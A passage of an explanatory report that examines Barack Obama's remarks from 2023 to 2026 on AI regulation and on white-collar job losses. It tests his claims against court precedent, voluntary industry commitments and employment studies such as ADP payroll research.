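This reasoning does not transfer easily to the internet, where one person can open a website without closing anybody else's. The Court made this point in 1997, when it refused to apply the broadcasting cases to online speech. It had already refused to extend them to newspapers. In 1974 it struck down a Florida law giving political candidates a right to reply to attacks in the press, despite its supporters' argument that a few owners controlled most papers. That decision would weigh against a similar argument about a few companies controlling most feeds.

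Patel asked whether the reasoning in *Red Lion* could work online. Obama conceded that "you have to find a different kind of hook". He suggested that public ownership of the airwaves was only another way of saying "this affects everybody". That may be true politically, but newspapers also affect everybody, and the Supreme Court protected them from similar regulation.

Obama was also wrong to say that "there was no sense that somehow that was anti-democratic". Broadcasters took their challenge to the Fairness Doctrine to the Supreme Court, and the FCC abandoned it in 1987 after concluding that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversy. Obama said he wasn't arguing that the old rules were good or bad, only that the country had made them before.

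### Feeds, copyright and government jobs

Patel quoted a prediction by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that AI would generate or edit more of what people see in their feeds, and asked Obama whether to "regulate that away". Obama said that feeding people what they already believe was bad for democracy, but he doubted that government could write good rules against it. He was happy for AI to help him buy jeans, but for politics and culture he hoped that companies would build alternatives. He thought people would want them, because his two daughters had found almost every social media app boring after a while.

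This is an optimistic view of the market, given what he had said at Stanford about advertising. The drop in use when Meta's researchers switched off the usual ranking in 2020 also counts against it, since people may complain about ranked feeds and still keep scrolling through them.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Pres. Obama talks AI copyright lawsuits with Nilay Patel on Decoder* (2023) reproduces the exchange on copyright. Patel guessed that an AI model could write a C plus Obama speech. "It'd be one of my worst speeches," Obama said. Patel asked whether companies should be free to train on authors' work. Obama set his own books aside because he and Michelle Obama had already sold plenty. He predicted that creators would find ways to get paid through the courts and regulators, and that their claims would be a "speed bump" for AI companies. He did not say whether he thought the training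 was lawful. His forecast has held up fairly well. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim over pirated books, and went on building models.

Obama told Patel that he thought of AI as "a tool, not a buddy", and had talked to designers about their habit of making chatbots seem human. He wanted government to help teach the public what AI models can and can't do. That requires officials who understand them, and he ended the interview by asking technologists to spend six months or a couple of years in public service. His model for this was the US Digital Service, which his administration had set up in 2014 to bring engineers into government. Trump turned that office into the US DOGE Service, the base for his cost-cutting campaign, on the same day he revoked Biden's order.

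### September 2026: a call for laws

By the summer of 2026 Obama was openly dissatisfied with AI regulation. The Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead* recounts his answers to two participants in its leadership programs. He told one that the United States needed "some public regulatory structure" to steer AI because private companies control it, and told the other that he had "not yet seen" an effective one. He wanted people working on AI to rally the public around a short list of issues: lost jobs, safeguards for AI agents (which carry out tasks on their own), and tools for telling real from fabricated content.

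On 10 September, Obama spoke about AI to Democratic donors at a private fundraiser with Hakeem Jeffries, which Raw Story's *Barack Obama's warning to Dems on 'dangerous' development* (2026) places in Manhattan. He said AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it", according to Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026). According to Сизов, he expected real benefits, such as faster drug development, if government did get on top of it. He wanted the party's 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for safety and the economy. He made a milder request of Jeffries, that once Jeffries was Speaker, Democrats should prepare a framework for "a very public conversation".

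Two days later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace of AI development, and within nine hours all four of the biggest labs had endorsed one, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Obama responded on 14 September with a written statement on social media, which the public knows largely through press reports. He welcomed the lab leaders' agreement but called voluntary standards insufficient. He sided with neither the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, nor the "doomers", who expect it to end in catastrophe. He demanded that Washington produce "concrete proposals, laws and regulations" on safety, jobs and children, according to a USA Today extract posted in *Hmmm* (Welborn, 2026).

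Obama had already refused both labels in 2023, when he told Patel that he did not want to "put the genie back in the bottle" and rejected the view that all caution is harmful. His opinion of voluntary standards had changed more. His 2023 statement praised Biden for "securing voluntary commitments from leading companies", and in the interview he defended the order against anyone who might ask, "Where's the teeth in this?" He expected regulation to develop over the next two to five years. Nearly three years later, the order was no longer in force and companies were again making promises.

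His emphasis also shifted, from arguing in 2023 that sensible rules need not slow innovation to welcoming a slowdown in 2026. But he was no more specific in 2026 about what a law should contain. The 2023 interview, in which he demanded disclosed protocols and independent checks, is still the better guide to the rules he wants.

### Trump, the critics and Congress

Trump had rejected the case for a slowdown the day before Obama's post. Reporters in Ireland asked him about the lab leaders' proposal, and he said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but named none, and blamed unidentified "negative forces" for the warnings, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune.

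The argument from China is serious because an American law would not bind Chinese companies. Obama answered that the United States should "take the lead" in setting safety standards for the world. In 2023 he had also called for cross-border rules and looked forward to the AI summit held in Britain that week. China and the United States both signed the summit's declaration on AI safety, which was not binding. Obama's position depends on China accepting binding rules, and he offered no evidence that it would.

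Conservative critics distrusted the regulators more than they disputed the risks. Americans for Prosperity's *President Biden’s Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration’s Hostility* (2023) warned that broad government oversight could hold back AI's benefits, as the group believed European policy had done, though the order required little from most companies beyond information. The New American's *Obama Wades Into AI Debate as Democrats Promote Greater Control* went further and accused Democrats of wanting to "weaponize" AI against their rivals. In a one-sentence comment on the 2026 post, Welborn similarly said that AI was just the kind of thing Democrats would want to control.

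Sargent argued from the left that the Democrats' case was too narrow and that they should "aim higher". Obama had advised donors to talk about safety, children and jobs "in very concrete ways". That may be easier for voters to follow, but it leaves out the larger question of who should control the technology, which Obama himself had raised with the foundation's leaders.

Neither Obama's reported remarks at the fundraiser nor the quoted parts of his post endorse any bill before Congress. The title of Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* suggests that supporters of legislation already had reason to doubt its prospects. Transformer also covered reactions to an AI order that Trump had signed earlier in 2026, which included a 30-day review period under a voluntary system. One critic, Dean Ball, feared that it would grow into a licensing regime.

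In October the White House and some of the leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation. The commitment is voluntary, the kind of standard Obama had called insufficient a month earlier.

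## Live remarks and posts: AI and white-collar jobs

Obama has warned about automation's effect on work since his first months out of office, but his focus shifted from drivers in 2017 to white-collar workers such as programmers, lawyers and accountants by 2025.

### From drivers to lawyers, 2017 to 2023

According to Fortune (2017), Obama told a food and innovation conference in Milan in May 2017 that 3 or 4 million Americans made their living by driving and would be out of work once vehicles drove themselves. His White House had estimated a lower number, which included jobs that would change but not disappear. He proposed spreading work more evenly, so that a few people did not work 80 or 90 hours a week for huge incomes while others had no work. He admitted that as president he had not entirely succeeded in planning for the industries that technology would eliminate.

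He went further in July 2018, in the Nelson Mandela Annual Lecture in Johannesburg. He said that AI was accelerating and would make it harder to give everybody meaningful work, but he gave no figures. He thought governments should consider ideas including a universal income (a regular payment to everyone, employed or not), a review of the working week, and retraining for young people. He also said that a job provides dignity, structure and purpose as well as money.

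In the 2023 *Decoder* interview, Obama asked, as a hypothetical, what would happen if AI could do 10 percent of existing jobs. He said people had been a little naive during his presidency to think that poorer workers could all retrain as programmers. Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs* quotes his next question, about what to tell young people if ChatGPT writes a better research memo than "the third-, fourth-year associate". An associate is a lawyer at a firm who has not become a partner, or co-owner. Obama thought the partner's expertise and judgment might be safer.

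As a remedy, he suggested better pay for jobs AI can't do, such as nursing, teaching and child care. He did not say who would pay. Governments and families cover much of the cost of these services, and AI does not automatically give either more money. If displaced office workers moved into care work, the extra applicants could hold wages down.

### Hamilton College, April 2025

At Hamilton College, Obama said that the advanced models available to companies could already code better than "let's call it 60, 70% of coders", according to the transcript published by Rev. He predicted that much routine programming would go away, that the best programmers would use AI to do more, and that law firms and accountants would face the same change. He expected AI to disrupt offices as much as automation had disrupted steel mills and textile factories.

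Obama named no source for the figure, and his phrasing suggests a rough guess. No standard test ranked models against working programmers. The closest published figures, which resemble his, measured the share of tasks a model solved. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 62 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, or 70 percent with extra computing. A model that solves 70 percent of the tasks in a test does not necessarily outperform 70 percent of programmers.

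In September 2024, OpenAI said its o1 model ranked in the 89th percentile against human competitors on questions from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. But contest problems are short and self-contained, and much of a programmer's job is understanding and changing a large body of existing code. In July 2025, the research group METR published a randomized trial of that kind of work. Sixteen experienced developers took 19 percent longer on projects they knew well when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial can be used to assess what Obama said in April 2025 but not what models can do now.

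Speaking at a liberal arts college, Obama advised students to choose a liberal arts education unless they were in the top 1 percent at coding. He did not expect machines to tell stories as well as people, show compassion, inspire a child or build a team. His advice rests on a prediction much like the one his White House made in 2016 about creativity and judgment. It also assumes that employers will pay for these skills, although he had complained two years before these remarks that they often don't.

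On policy, he asked questions instead of proposing answers. He said people would have to decide how to share what the economy produced, what was fair, and how to find purpose if they no longer got it from work. He thought this might come in five or ten years.

### A post on X and the Connecticut Forum

Obama's post on X followed a much more specific forecast from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The forecast was his own judgment, not the result of a published study. He knew better than most people what the next models could do, but he also had a commercial interest in selling them.

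Days later Obama shared articles that he said described AI's rapidly accelerating effect on jobs and the economy. He called for public discussion of how to get the benefits and limit the harms, but gave no estimate of his own and proposed no policy. The post shows that he thought the warnings deserved attention, not that he accepted Amodei's figures.

At the Connecticut Forum in Hartford in June 2025, Obama said AI was coming "faster than you think" and was not overhyped. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he had been talking backstage to people connected with local businesses, and he guaranteed that they would start to see shifts in white-collar work. He again gave no figure. He said Americans needed to recover enough trust in one another to act together, or they would not solve this problem or any other.

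By the summer of 2026, Obama was describing job losses as a fact. He told young leaders that AI was already replacing coding jobs in Silicon Valley and might soon outdo some trained radiologists at recognizing patterns, according to the Obama Foundation's account of the conversations. The radiology example shows why such claims call for caution. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but hospitals have kept hiring them, partly because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

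### Colgate University and the 50–50 claim

Obama made his most detailed argument about office jobs at Colgate University on 18 September 2026, a week after he urged Democratic donors to plan for displacement. The public account of these remarks comes from press reports, including *Obama varnar för AI:s jobbslakt* (Stenlund, 2026), which summarized them for the Swedish business site Realtid from a report by the American site Moneywise.

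According to Stenlund, Obama said that less than a year earlier, people had supplied about 90 percent of what AI models learned, and the models themselves 5 to 10 percent. He said the split was now close to even and the models might eventually supply 90 percent. He concluded that AI could improve much faster.

This reflects a real trend in how developers train language models. They first train a model on a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. They then increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. This lets the model learn from its own attempts without a person writing out each solution.

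But Stenlund's report gives no source for Obama's percentages, and there is no accepted way to measure them. A developer could count words of training data, hours of computing or improvement on a test, and would get a different split each time. Elon Musk's company xAI indicated in July 2025 that the first and later stages of training its Grok 4 model had used about equal amounts of computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek said that December that the later stages for its V3.2 model had used more than 10 percent as much computing as the first. These figures resemble Obama's, but they come from different companies and in the reverse order, and computing is not the same as learning. People also still write many of the problems and decide what counts as a good answer. Obama had talked with the heads of two frontier labs and may have heard the percentages privately.

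In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic gave a similar-sounding percentage. It estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. The figure measures how much of one company's research AI led, whereas Obama was describing where a model's knowledge comes from. Either percentage could be high while the other was low. For example, an AI could lead the research on a new model that learned mostly from human writing.

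Neither percentage says how many people will lose their jobs. For that, Obama relied on an argument about what employers would do.

### The law firm example

Law firms employ many junior associates to research cases, review documents and write drafts. Obama argued that AI is quite expensive for law firms, and that they invest in it because they can then do the work without those associates. In his 2023 example he had compared the quality of two memos, and he now explained why a firm would act on that comparison.

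The argument depends on the amount of legal work staying the same. Suppose a firm has 100 associates, and AI lets them do each case in 60 percent of the time. If clients bring the same number of cases, the firm needs only 60 associates. But if the firm lowers its prices and clients bring two thirds more cases, it still needs all 100. Many people and small businesses go without a lawyer because they can't afford one, so some extra demand is likely. The Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom similarly said in Axios' *AI Threatens Big Law's Talent Pipeline* (2026) that AI might create new legal business from needs that nobody currently meets. That may not be enough to keep every associate busy, especially at large corporate firms, whose clients can already afford lawyers.

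A firm can also profit from AI without cutting staff, by taking on more clients or making fewer mistakes. In a survey of 2,275 professionals reported by Fortune (2025), 53 percent said their firm had earned a return on at least one use of AI. Thomson Reuters, which commissioned the survey, sells AI tools to lawyers and accountants.

Some firms appear to be behaving as Obama described. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reported that the law firm Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology positions. The American Arbitration Association's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Bet and the Future of Junior Lawyers* discusses a reported $500 million investment by Kirkland & Ellis in its own AI platform. The firm will need to recoup an investment of that size, but employing fewer associates is only one way to do so.

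Obama's example also leaves out training. Associates learn by doing the routine work, and some of them become the partners whose judgment he thought was safer. Cooley's *AI Tests Lawyers’ Will to Keep Training the Models in Our Minds* (2026) accepts that AI breaks the link between producing work and learning from it. It proposes that firms use the time they save to teach, and require young lawyers to explain their reasoning as well as hand in a finished document. That costs money, and a rival that hasn't paid for training may hire away the lawyers a firm has trained, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others.

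Jason Furman, a former Obama adviser who worried in 2016 that the country did not have enough AI, has considered the same problem. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he discussed the staff of the Council of Economic Advisers, where he had his first job. Given a choice between 20 economists and today's AI, he had told Axios, "I would somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems".

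### What payroll records show

The evidence closest to Obama's example comes from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) sorted occupations by AI exposure and tracked employment by age. After allowing for changes that affected a whole firm, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to others.

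Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen extended their data to June 2026 in a revision, which they summarized in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). They now put the gap at 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier on the same measure. The original 13 percent was calculated differently, so it is not comparable with these figures.

The 19 percent is the gap in employment between two groups of these young workers, not the share of jobs lost. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, their employment has fallen about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown about 10 percent in the three least exposed fifths. For every 100 workers each group started with, the more exposed group now has about 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 in the less exposed group. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed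 jobs.

The details fit Obama's law firm example well. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing workers, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. The declines were in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to help with their work. Young workers also lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge from practice, which is much the same distinction Obama had drawn between the associate and the partner.

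Across the economy as a whole, however, employment grew. In a sample of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, it rose about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, according to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*. Even in the most exposed occupations, it rose about 4 percent. These figures are far from what Amodei forecast, although his five-year period runs until 2030.

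The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence that AI caused it, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that it did. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for interest rates and remote work. However, it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI came into wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and the estimates that account for a firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the researchers set them up.

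### Why other studies find less

In an October 2025 study, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, and the Brookings Institution measured how much the share of workers in each occupation had changed since ChatGPT's release. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households. The researchers found no discernible disruption from AI. They found that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had in the early years of the internet, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT.

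This is more compatible with the payroll study than it seems. If a law firm replaces a 24-year-old associate with a 45-year-old one, the mix of occupations stays the same. Young people in highly exposed jobs are also a small part of the workforce, so a household survey includes few of them, and even a large change in their employment barely moves the national figures. The Yale method would detect the broad upheaval Amodei forecast, but it could easily miss the early stages of what Obama described.

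Studies of individual firms and workers disagree partly because they follow different people. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) used résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate AI. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer junior workers, while senior employment kept growing. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing weakens the case that AI caused them, because ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year.

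In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. They found that AI had almost no effect on either by the end of 2024, and their sample was large enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 2 percent. Workers who used AI saved about 3 percent of their working time. The study mostly follows people who already had jobs, so it is less suited to detecting whether employers hired fewer people. It also ended before AI agents came into wide use.

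Figures from 2026 are inconclusive. Unemployment among recent American graduates rose to 5.6 percent early in the year, according to Stenlund, who cites Stanford researchers. That rate covers graduates in every field, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed to weak hiring. In a third-quarter Gallup survey, 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day.

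If many firms were already doing the same work with far fewer people, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that it rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. But a few large law firms could hire half as many new associates without changing that figure.
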